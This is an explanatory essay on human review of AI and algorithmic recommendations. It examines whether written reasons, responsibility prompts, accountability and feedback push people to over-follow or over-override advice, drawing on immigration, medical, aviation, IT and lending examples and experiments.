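The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description in a case about whether the department could withhold parts of its documents, which did not settle whether the design was lawful. Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, arguing among other things that the human review was inadequate. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Commissioner is investigating and that the group wants an enforcement notice to stop the department from processing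 personal data with IPIC and a second tool. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), showed no outcome in May 2026. In October 2026, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was using or testing.

### What extra effort does to corrections

The annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* gives some idea of how a one-sided burden affects decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. Some participants, chosen at random,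 only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

Requiring participants to enter a correction led them to reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted and the paper's summary emphasises, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that adjusted for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy.

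The mix of right and wrong suggestions makes this result more awkward for critics of one-sided rules. The researchers scored seven suggestions per person, four wrong and three right. If accuracy stayed the same, every 3-point rise in the share of wrong suggestions accepted must have come with a 4-point fall in the share of right suggestions rejected. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, the same changes would prevent 3.2 mistaken overrides per 100 cases and add only 0.6 compliance errors, though people might behave differently with a better tool. One unusual table may also have affected the result. Only 21% of participants judged its suggestion correctly, because seeing that it was right took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity.

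The drop in mistaken rejections has two plausible explanations. People who had to supply a better figure may have looked for one, failed to find it and realised that the suggestion was right. Or they may have accepted suggestions they doubted to save effort, and some of those happened to be right. The first explanation supports requiring reasons for overriding, because people who can't think of a reason may not have a good one. Under the second, the requirement only raises the threshold for overriding. This fits a habit that survey researchers know well, in which people choose whichever answer spares them a follow-up question.

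Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the emissions task, both put a wrong label in a dataset. In immigration enforcement, wrongly rejecting a recommendation may delay a case that officials could return to later, while wrongly accepting one may start action against someone who should have been left alone. A burden could therefore do harm in immigration enforcement even if it didn't reduce accuracy.

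Entering a number is also different from writing a reason, and nobody in the experiment had to do anything extra to accept a suggestion. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required more documentation. A search found no randomised comparison of one-sided and symmetric rules.

Beck and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which one group of people judges whether each suggestion is right and a second group corrects the ones the first group flags. The judges would then have no extra work to avoid by accepting a suggestion. In IPIC, a caseworker could mark a recommendation as unsuitable with one click and leave a separate team to find out why. This would remove the extra work of overriding without adding any to following. But the second team would have to reconstruct what the caseworker saw, which could take longer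 than asking, and a caseworker who never has to explain a rejection may reject more good recommendations.

### The medical boards' guidance

Guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline American doctors, comes closer to treating following and overriding alike. Under *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a doctor who follows an AI's proposed treatment "should be prepared to provide a rationale". A doctor who chooses a different treatment "should document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

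Doctors need a reason whether they follow or override algorithmic advice, but the FSMB explicitly tells only those who override it to write the reason down. Suppose software recommends one drug for a patient and the doctor prescribes another. The doctor has to add an explanation to the notes that day. A colleague who prescribes the recommended drug may never have to explain the choice, and can work out a reason later if someone asks. Documenting an override takes time, but it also gives the doctor some protection, because a reason written before anyone knows the outcome is more convincing than one written after a complaint.

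FSMB reduces the difference in a later sentence, which also calls for documentation of how the doctor used, or will use, any result that an AI tool produces. The colleague therefore has to record that the software recommended the drug and that the prescription followed the recommendation. Read strictly, this requirement could allow the entry to leave out the reason, but a more generous reading would include why the doctor agreed with the result, making the two duties nearly the same. A board that wanted symmetry could remove the doubt by using the word "document" for both.

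The required content of the reason is a larger problem. FSMB advises that a doctor's reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation "would not uphold the standard of care", meaning the level of treatment that the profession regards as acceptable. Often two treatments are both acceptable. A doctor who thinks the one the AI did not recommend would suit a patient slightly better has a good clinical reason to override, but that reason does not meet FSMB's test, so the AI's choice becomes the default.

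Elsewhere, the guidance applies a more even test. When an algorithm is too complex to explain, the doctor should still offer a reasonable account of how it reached its output and of "why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care". Under this wording, a doctor can justify an override by showing that their own treatment is acceptable, without having to show that the AI's is unacceptable. The two tests give different results whenever both treatments are acceptable, which is when a doctor might want some freedom to disagree. This second test is the better model for a symmetric rule.

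In one respect, FSMB is stricter about following AI recommendations than about overriding them. A doctor who simply carries out a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be", whereas the duty to defend an override arises when the outcome is poor. But a patient who recovers is unlikely to complain, so boards may seldom have cause to check whether the doctor had a rationale.

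State boards also enforce documentation duties. According to FSMB, 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 were based on inadequate medical records. That figure covers all kinds of records and predates the guidance, but it suggests that failing to document an override could by itself lead to discipline.

The wording may change. In 2026 the federation set up a workgroup on AI in medical practice, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*. The group will review the 2024 policy, identify good practice on documentation and other subjects, and then draft recommendations or model guidelines. The announcement contains no new rule on giving reasons. It particularly emphasizes tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor, so the wording on overrides may not be a priority.

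### Equal costs and formulaic reasons

Suppose the medical boards or the Home Office required a written reason for following advice as well as for overriding it. If each reason took 2 units of effort, the effort would no longer affect the choice, and the override threshold in the earlier example would fall from 0.6 back to 0.5.

This works only if the two reasons take equal effort, and even identical forms can require very different amounts of work. A nurse who gave fluids in the Nevada case could have written "sepsis alert, per protocol", while Adam Hart would have had to explain the dialysis catheter, the patient's kidneys and the danger to her lungs. The algorithm or the protocol often supplies a reason for following, but someone who overrides has to construct one. The nurse could also reuse the same phrase for later alerts. If practice cuts the effort of giving a reason for following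 from 2 units to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.59, and the symmetric rule becomes almost as lopsided as the one it replaced.

Formulaic reasons also defeat the rule's other purpose, which is to get people to check. Someone who writes "agree with recommendation" may have studied the file for ten minutes or never opened it. A supervisor who sees a reason in every file may wrongly assume that someone checked every case, so a stock phrase can be more misleading than an empty box, which shows that nobody gave a reason.

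However, careful staff may also give short, repetitive reasons, because honest reasons for following a tool will look much alike when it is usually right and the cases are routine. If an employer required an original explanation each time, following the tool would take more work than overriding it. Some staff would then reject good advice just to avoid the extra writing.

### What to ask, and when

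A menu of reasons is quick to use and makes it easy to count how often each fault occurs, but it includes only the reasons its designers anticipated. A similar menu for following the advice could make both decisions equally quick. However, users would soon click an option such as "consistent with the file" as a routine way to approve the advice. Free text allows unexpected reasons but takes more effort and leads to more stock phrases.

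A narrower question on the form might work better than either, such as which fact in the patient's or applicant's record most supports the decision and which counts most against it. A stock phrase cannot properly answer that question, and a reviewer can check the answer against the record. However, asking for contrary evidence might make people doubt correct advice.

The timing of a request for reasons may matter as much as its wording. A reason written after the decision is partly a defence of it, and the writer has little incentive to look for problems. If the form asks for the important facts before the accept and reject buttons appear, the answer can still change the decision. Accepting and rejecting also take the same effort, because the person fills in the form before choosing. This order would not suit every setting. A nurse whose patient's blood pressure is falling, for example, should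 be able to treat the patient first and write the reason afterwards.

If staff override 10 recommendations in 100 and each reason takes a minute to write, requiring reasons only for overrides takes 10 minutes, while requiring them for every decision takes 100. An employer can avoid most of that time by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, as long as the chance of selection doesn't depend on the decision. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, and assumes that people treat a one-in-ten chance of having to write a reason as a tenth of the effort of writing one.

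| Rule (illustration) | Reasons per 100 cases | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every override | 10 | 0.60 |
| Every decision | 100 | 0.50 |
| Every override and a random tenth of follows | 19 | 0.59 |
| A random tenth of all decisions | 10 | 0.50 |

The third rule hardly changes the threshold, because a person who overrides must still write a reason and a person who follows probably won't have to. The fourth rule removes this difference, but it produces only about one reason for an override per 100 cases, so it is a poor way to find faults in the algorithm.

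An employer can adjust the length of the task as well as how often staff must do it. It could ask for a one-minute reason in half of all overrides and a nine-minute review in one of every 18 follows. Both average 30 seconds per decision, and 100 cases with 10 overrides and 90 follows would yield five explanations of each kind. Staff may dislike a rare nine-minute review more than the 30-second average suggests, so the employer would need to test different lengths.

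Asking for reasons only after the decision makes people prepare to explain any case, because they can't be careful with the cases they know will need a reason and quick with the rest. The FSMB's demand that doctors "be prepared" to give a rationale for following advice works a little like this, but bad outcomes probably trigger most of the requests. Random selection would also reach cases where a doctor followed the advice and nobody complained.

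### Who reads the reasons

Writing a reason takes time, and it may also increase the blame workers expect if the reason goes to a manager who can discipline them rather than to the team maintaining the algorithm. A workplace could require the same kind of reasons for following and overriding the algorithm and still treat the two unequally if managers read only the reasons for overriding. To avoid that, managers would have to review both kinds of decision and react equally to equally harmful mistakes.

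The people who read these reasons can also change over time. Home Office staff give reasons for rejecting the tool's advice so that the department can find faults in its rules and data, but stored reasons can be put to other uses, such as comparing how often individual officials disagree with the tool. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Only 18% agreed that the possible reuse of their records was a concern, which suggests that organisations give this little thought. Staff who suspect that their fault reports will be used to appraise them have an incentive to report fewer faults.

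The survey covered record-keeping about algorithmic systems in general, not reasons for overriding in particular, but its results are relevant to a rule that would create a record for every decision. Of the respondents, 58% said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the change was positive. Some described employees becoming more careful and thorough. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets and reversing them after the audit. These are self-reports from people recruited online, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how common it is.

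Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations reshape work to fit the records they have to keep. People may put events into convenient categories, adjust what they write, or avoid activities that leave a record. Avoidance is a particular danger when officials must give written reasons for rejecting advice but not for accepting it, because an official can leave a shorter record by accepting more. If both decisions require reasons, accepting more no longer shortens the record, although the official can still write the same sentence in every file.

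## Telling decision-makers what they are responsible for

An organisation can also tell people what they will have to answer for, without asking them to write anything. Hospital software might state at login that the doctor alone is responsible for the diagnosis, or show a reminder when the doctor and the algorithm disagree. These responsibility prompts are easy to add and are meant to change how responsible people feel. They change the blame people face only if managers act on them.

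A prompt's wording determines whether it should make people more or less willing to override advice. Suppose a doctor's total loss is 15 from a mistaken override and 10 from a compliance error, so the override threshold is 15/25, or 0.6. A reminder that "you are responsible for the final decision" should make both mistakes feel worse. If it adds 5 to each loss, the threshold falls to 20/35, or 0.57. If it adds 25 to each, the threshold falls to 40/75, or 0.53. Larger equal additions make the original difference of 5 matter less, but the threshold stays above 0.5. A reminder that mentions only departures from the advice has the opposite effect. Adding 5 to the loss from a mistaken override alone raises the threshold to 20/30, or 0.67.

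### An experiment with 96 physicians

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several such statements. They recruited 105 licensed doctors in China through an online research platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination.

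For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor went on to the next case. If they differed, the software gave the doctor the option to revise.

The control group read nothing about responsibility. The full-responsibility group read that the doctor was solely responsible for the final decision, whether or not AI was involved. The equal-responsibility group read that responsibility was shared. In the fourth group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's saw a prompt to check the information and take responsibility for the final decision.

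| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in points (95% confidence interval) | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

The disagreement prompts added about one and a quarter correct diagnoses per doctor. With so few doctors, the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 points, but even a 4-point gain would be useful in a hospital. The loss in the equal-responsibility group was not quite statistically significant (*P* = .07).

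The result for full responsibility is weak support for Liu and Wu's suggestion that liability pressure alone may not overcome doctors' biases. Nobody in the simulation faced any liability, and the interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. Doctors in the control group also probably assumed that they were responsible for their own diagnoses, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the statement.

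### What "equal responsibility" meant

In the equal-responsibility group, Liu and Wu divided responsibility between the doctor and another party. They did not tell doctors that they would be as responsible for following the advice as for overriding it, so despite its name, the group did not test a remedy for the responsibility asymmetry. The paper describes the other party as the AI's developers, who can pay damages, while the protocol describes it as the AI system itself, which cannot.

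Sharing responsibility in this way could even create an asymmetry. A developer can plausibly take half the blame when a doctor follows wrong advice, but hardly any when the doctor rejects correct advice. Suppose both mistakes originally carry a penalty of 10 for the doctor, and sharing halves only the penalty for following wrong advice. The doctor should then follow advice whenever its probability of being wrong is below 10/15, or 0.67, instead of 0.5, and so should follow more often. Doctors in this group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

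### More revision after disagreement

Doctors who saw the disagreement prompts also agreed with the AI more often than the control group and revised more of their diagnoses. Because revising more most likely meant overriding the AI less, the gain in accuracy doesn't show that responsibility prompts make people more willing to reject advice. The prompts may have worked mainly by preventing mistaken overrides. That is useful if doctors tend to stick to their first answers, as people did in most of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

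Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so readers can't separate the two kinds of error. The omission also makes it hard to explain why the equal-responsibility and disagreement-prompt groups differed by 22 points in final accuracy when they did not differ significantly in how often they revised. If both groups started out equally accurate, the prompted doctors must have corrected many more diagnoses than they spoiled, while the other group had a much smaller net gain or a net loss. That would mean the prompted doctors were better at telling good advice from bad.

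But a model of that generation should do well on licensing questions, and if it was right nearly every time, revising toward its answers could hardly have made doctors less accurate. The groups' accuracy may instead have differed from the start. Liu and Wu found no significant differences in initial accuracy, but with groups of 24, a difference of several points could fail to reach significance.

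It is also unclear which part of the intervention helped. According to the protocol, doctors in the disagreement-prompt group saw the AI's confidence level as well. A doctor who sees 95% confidence in one diagnosis and 55% in another has a reason to treat them differently, even without a sentence about responsibility. The prompt also included an instruction to check the information, which concerns method rather than responsibility. A fairer comparison would give another group the same confidence figures and instruction, and leave out only the words about responsibility.

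Timing does not fully explain the result either. Liu and Wu contrast prompts at the moment of conflict with static statements made before the task. But they also report that the software showed each group its own message during every case, so the full-responsibility group received reminders too.

Liu and Wu also did not measure whether doctors felt more responsible. Their closest measure was how much credit doctors took for the diagnoses. Doctors who saw the disagreement prompts were less inclined than the control group to credit the diagnoses entirely to themselves, and they found the task less demanding. Neither finding suggests that the prompts worked by making doctors feel a heavier personal burden. The trial registry's entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the intervention as lasting about 10 minutes.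 With ten cases, doctors had about a minute for each, which left little time for careful checking.

A prompt triggered by disagreement also misses cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which happened fairly often in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Showing the prompt in a random sample of cases where they agree would cover some of these errors, but it would also interrupt doctors in many cases where both were right. Liu and Wu warn that frequent prompts could lose their effect over time.

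### The calibration score

The disagreement-prompt group also had by far the best calibration score, which is meant to show how well doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. Liu and Wu define the score as the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. Confidence is a seven-point rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and correctness is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A doctor who is completely confident in a wrong diagnosis would score 1 for that case.

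The published figures do not fit a case-by-case calculation. Doctors in the disagreement-prompt group were wrong 28% of the time but had an average score of 0.040. Even if they had been completely confident in every correct diagnosis, their confidence ratings for the wrong ones would have had to average below 2 out of 7. Few doctors would submit a diagnosis with so little confidence, and these doctors would have had to do so almost every time they were wrong.

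More likely, Liu and Wu averaged each doctor's confidence and accuracy over the ten cases and then took the difference. According to the ISRCTN entry, they calculated calibration after doctors had finished all the cases, which is consistent with this. If so, and if doctors were overconfident on average, mean confidence was about 74% in the control group and 76% with the disagreement prompts. The prompts would then have hardly changed doctors' confidence, and the calibration score would have improved because accuracy did. The equal-responsibility group would have been the most confident, at about 88%, and the least accurate.

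A score based on averages is a poor measure of whether doctors know when to doubt themselves. A doctor who gets seven out of ten cases right, and is about 70% confident in each, would have a nearly perfect score without any idea which three were wrong, and doctors need that knowledge to decide when to override the algorithm.

The trial's registration is another reason to wait for a replication. Liu and Wu registered the trial after it had ended, and the journal's editor added a notice advising readers to assess the paper's claims carefully, though the editor judged the risk of bias to be low. Liu and Wu say they filed their plan on a separate preregistration site before collecting data. The registry lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025, before ethics approval on 27 December. One of those dates may be a clerical error, but their order makes the timeline hard to check.

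### Early experiments on accountability

Psychologists were studying a similar idea in the 1990s, mostly with cockpit automation, and they usually called it accountability. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain one's actions to other people. A pilot can feel responsible for a landing without expecting to have to explain it to anyone.

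People can follow automated advice even when they have reliable evidence that it is wrong. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

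These were compliance errors, which Skitka calls commission errors. Students also made omission errors, missing problems because the aid hadn't mentioned them. Still, those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Any remedy that made people generally suspicious of the aid could have eliminated that advantage.

Early results on accountability were promising. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved performance, according to Wilkins's summary. The improvement suggests that people did not start rejecting large numbers of correct instructions,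 which would probably have worsened their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

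This does not show that making pilots feel accountable would reduce their errors, and the part of the study that could have shown a causal effect found none. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots who remember checking carefully may also be more inclined to report having felt accountable.

The null result resembles the one for full responsibility in Liu and Wu's experiment. In both, researchers told trained professionals something their job had presumably already taught them. Students in a simulator lack that background, so an instruction about accountability gives them more new information. This would explain why the same idea worked better on students, but no study has tested the explanation directly.

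### Accountable for accuracy, performance or process

What people are accountable for affects which mistakes they try to avoid. Accountability for accuracy covers both following bad advice and overriding good advice, so it should push the override threshold toward 0.5. Accountability for overall performance usually also covers speed and volume. A clinic that judges its doctors partly on how many patients they see gives them a reason to accept the software's suggestion quickly, even if it also counts their errors.

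Someone accountable for the decision process has to explain how they reached a decision, whatever its outcome. The written justifications in the previous section are one form of this accountability. In principle, it best supports appropriate reliance, because "the software told me to" is a poor explanation whether the software was right or wrong. In practice, much depends on the audience, since a manager who thinks staff should follow the protocol will accept that explanation.

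Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock which found that accountability generally helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. An employee who knows what the boss thinks can save effort by agreeing. The audience is rarely unknown in workplaces, since most people have a fair idea of their supervisor's views about the new system.

There is little evidence on process accountability with AI. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-management game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and earned different scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently an account of the same experiment, reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the AI and took more time. However, the extra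 sharing and time are at most signs of engagement, because participants were cooperating with a partner and had no right or wrong recommendations to judge.

Haduong and Smith (2024) ran a more relevant test of accountability for accuracy in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, using money instead of a supervisor. They asked about 300 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one part of the experiment they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The AI was right about half the reviews they saw.

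A fine for any wrong answer treats both kinds of mistake alike, but it did not improve judgment. When the fine applied, participants were less successful at keeping a correct answer against wrong advice, by 6% if they saw no explanation and by 8% if they read one written by ChatGPT. The effect on accepting correct advice had no clear direction. This is probably because people spot fake reviews with only about 55% accuracy, hardly better than chance, and responsibility prompts, like cognitive forcing, can't give people expertise they lack. The fine made participants care more about a distinction they could not make, and some apparently just accepted the AI's answer.

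### When scrutiny makes people reject good advice

People can also feel too exposed when they follow an algorithm. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) shows this with 220 Americans who each classified 50 blurred photographs. In each round they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", then saw the AI's answer and could switch to it. Almog told them truthfully that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly picked round was correct.

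Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won. Half learned in advance that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The caller was a stranger who had no power over their pay, and Almog described the review in neutral terms.

Just expecting that conversation made people less likely to adopt the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, people in the control group switched to its answer 79% of the time, compared with about 72% for those expecting a review. Final accuracy was also lower among those expecting a review, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Their first answers were no less accurate and they did not spend significantly longer deciding whether to switch, so they had not replaced the AI's help with more effort.

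Almog's figures also suggest that the extra rejections were little more selective than chance. First answers were right about 47% of the time and differed from the AI's in about 55% of rounds, so switching in a randomly chosen disagreement would gain (85 − 47)/55, or about 0.69 correct answers on average. Across all rounds, people expecting a review switched 4.5 points less often and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, or 0.60 correct answers for each recommendation they gave up. That is slightly less than they would have lost by rejecting recommendations at random, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

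Almog deliberately drew attention to one side of the decision. The caller would discuss how often people had adopted the AI's answer, and many seem to have assumed that adopting it often would look lazy. Of those expecting a review, 42 said the coming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 people in the control group. An employer who tries to catch rubber-stamping by tracking how often staff accept recommendations could have the same effect, but stronger, because staff will see the reviewer again.

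Almog notes that image concerns could also lead people to follow the AI more, since a person who rarely uses it may look resistant to new technology. That pressure might well arise in a department proud of its expensive new software. In an exploratory analysis, the review reduced following by 9.6 points more among non-white participants than among white participants, who did not respond to it. The subgroups were small, but an employer introducing such a review would have reason to check whether it affects some staff more than others.

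### Why experienced staff may fear following more

The responsibility asymmetry can also be reversed in ordinary work, making it riskier to follow advice than to override it. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* studied IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. The company had built a tool that read a request for help, listed likely solutions from a library of about 7,000, and carried out whichever one the employee chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but staff did not know this figure.

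In the experiment, 154 volunteers were each assigned four requests to resolve with the tool and, in most cases, the same four to resolve by hand. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced did worse with it, and those with ten or more years did about the same either way. The newest and the most senior staff often rejected a correct suggestion, usually by sending the request back for someone to resolve by hand.

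The newest and the most senior staff seem to have had different reasons for sending requests back. The requests that the newest staff sent back took others about nine minutes longer than the ones the newest staff attempted, which suggests they were struggling with hard problems. The requests that senior staff sent back were no harder than those they kept. In interviews, senior staff said they did not want to run a solution "blindly" when so many systems were connected. One worried that a solution might bring down a key server, and said an inexperienced employee would never think of that. Allen and Choudhury conclude that the most experienced staff felt more accountable for the unintended consequences of accepting the tool's advice.

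That conclusion rests on what people said afterwards. Allen and Choudhury neither measured nor varied felt accountability, and senior staff also trusted their own knowledge more than the tool's, which could explain the rejections by itself. Seniority does not always have this effect. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that the more experienced pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study were more prone to omission errors, that is, to relying too heavily on the automation to alert them.

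The difference may depend on what happens if the person does nothing. In the IT department, accepting the advice set off an action that could break something, while sending the request back only left a colleague waiting. An employee could expect more blame for a crashed server than for a slow reply. In the cockpit, omission errors required no action. This fits the earlier point that blame depends on which option looks cautious, so an employer has to find out whether people expect more blame for following advice or for overriding it before trying to correct the imbalance.

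The experiment may also make senior staff look more mistaken than they are in their daily work. The organisers made sure the tool's list always included the correct solution, so anyone who rejected the whole list passed up a right answer. With live systems, where the list might contain nothing suitable, some of that caution would prevent damage. Still, reminding these employees that they are responsible for whatever they run would make them focus even more on the consequences of running a wrong solution, which they already overweigh. A prompt that also mentioned the colleague who can't work until someone fixes the problem would at least remind them of the harm a mistaken override can do.

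## Feedback on mistakes made by following advice

A responsibility prompt can make people care more about compliance errors, but it can't show them which recommendations they were wrong to follow. Ordinary feedback often doesn't show them either. An organisation may review cases only when staff override the advice, so it doesn't examine those where they follow it. Some decisions also make it impossible to find out whether they were right.

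Computer scientists use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where a decision determines whether its outcome can be observed. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only if it hires them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that the same problem arises when courts refuse bail, since they can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If only some patients get the definitive test, a hospital's estimate of its diagnostic accuracy can be wrong.

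### What a bank would see

Suppose a bank's software makes 200 recommendations, half to lend and half to refuse, and loan officers follow 170 of them. Lending to someone who defaults is an error, and so is refusing someone who would have repaid.

| Recommendation (illustration) | Decision | Applicants | Errors | Errors the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | Followed, loan made | 90 | 9 compliance errors | 9 |
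| Lend | Overridden, loan refused | 10 | 6 mistaken overrides | 0 |
| Refuse | Followed, loan refused | 80 | 24 compliance errors | 0 |
| Refuse | Overridden, loan made | 20 | 5 mistaken overrides | 5 |

The officers made 44 errors. Banning overrides would have raised the total to 52, because the software was wrong about 19 of the 30 applicants on whom officers overrode it. The ban would have prevented one default but lost the bank nine good loans, so it makes sense only if a default costs more than nine times what a good loan earns. However, the bank can see only the 14 errors that ended in default. In its records, 10% of the loans made on the software's advice went bad, against 25% of the loans made despite it, so a reviewer could easily conclude that officers should stop overriding.

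If the bank also limits its reviews to overrides, it finds 5 of the 44 errors. All five are mistaken overrides, and it finds none of the 33 compliance errors.

The table also shows that professionals can discover a mistake after following advice to take a risk, but not after following advice to hold back. Feedback is therefore most lopsided when the software recommends caution, which is also when professionals probably have the most to fear from overriding it.

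Experience may not correct the false impression. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models someone who supervises a machine that gives advice on decisions such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only after deciding to act. Under some conditions, the supervisor never learns whether the machine is better than they are and keeps overruling it regularly. The supervisor can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. According to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an ESMT Berlin article about the research, frequent overriding isn't always a sign of distrust, because some people have had no chance to learn how good the machine is. The model is mathematical, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

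### Reviewing a sample of followed cases

An organisation could look for compliance errors by reviewing some of the cases in which staff followed the advice. For example, staff at a hospital with the 80% accurate tool from the earlier illustration might accept 60% of its wrong recommendations and reject 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, they would follow 880 recommendations, of which 120 were wrong, and override the other 120, of which 40 were right.

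The hospital draws a random tenth of the followed cases (88) and adds all 120 overrides. It removes the recommendation and the final decision from each file and shuffles the files, so that reviewers can't tell which group a case came from or simply agree with the earlier decision. The reviewers decide each case afresh, and the hospital compares their answers with the originals.

The last step is to multiply the compliance errors by ten, because the hospital reviewed only a tenth of the followed cases. It would expect to find about 12 compliance errors and 40 mistaken overrides. Multiplying gives about 120 compliance errors, three times the number of mistaken overrides. Without this step, mistaken overrides would appear more than three times as common as compliance errors.

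A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 12 errors in 88 cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 190. That may be enough for a department to learn which way it errs, but not for an individual. Someone who handled 100 cases would have about nine cases in the sample where they followed the advice, and perhaps one error among them.

The reviewers also need a way to establish the right answer. A bank could do this by lending small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, but a court could not reasonably release defendants at random. Where there is no outcome to observe, reviewers have to rely on expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients, including some whose recovery nobody ever observes. It uses ordinary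 accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the others, experts' estimates of what would have happened. Keeping the two groups apart is sensible because experts may share a tool's blind spots.

### Reports that count both kinds of error

A personal report can use the same information. For someone who handled 100 cases with that tool, it might show that they accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 4 of 80 right ones, for a total of 16 errors. It should also show that they would have made 20 errors by following every recommendation. Without that comparison, a person who sees 12 compliance errors may conclude that the tool or their own judgment is useless.

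Feedback that lists only the errors people made by following advice could do harm, because it gives them a reason to override more often. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

### Seeded cases with known answers

To test X-ray screeners without waiting for real mistakes, airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this is usually done for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image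 Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message also appears if the screener misses a fictional threat or raises an alarm when the system added nothing.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. Scores on the fictional threats predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But each screener needed about 100 tests for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390.

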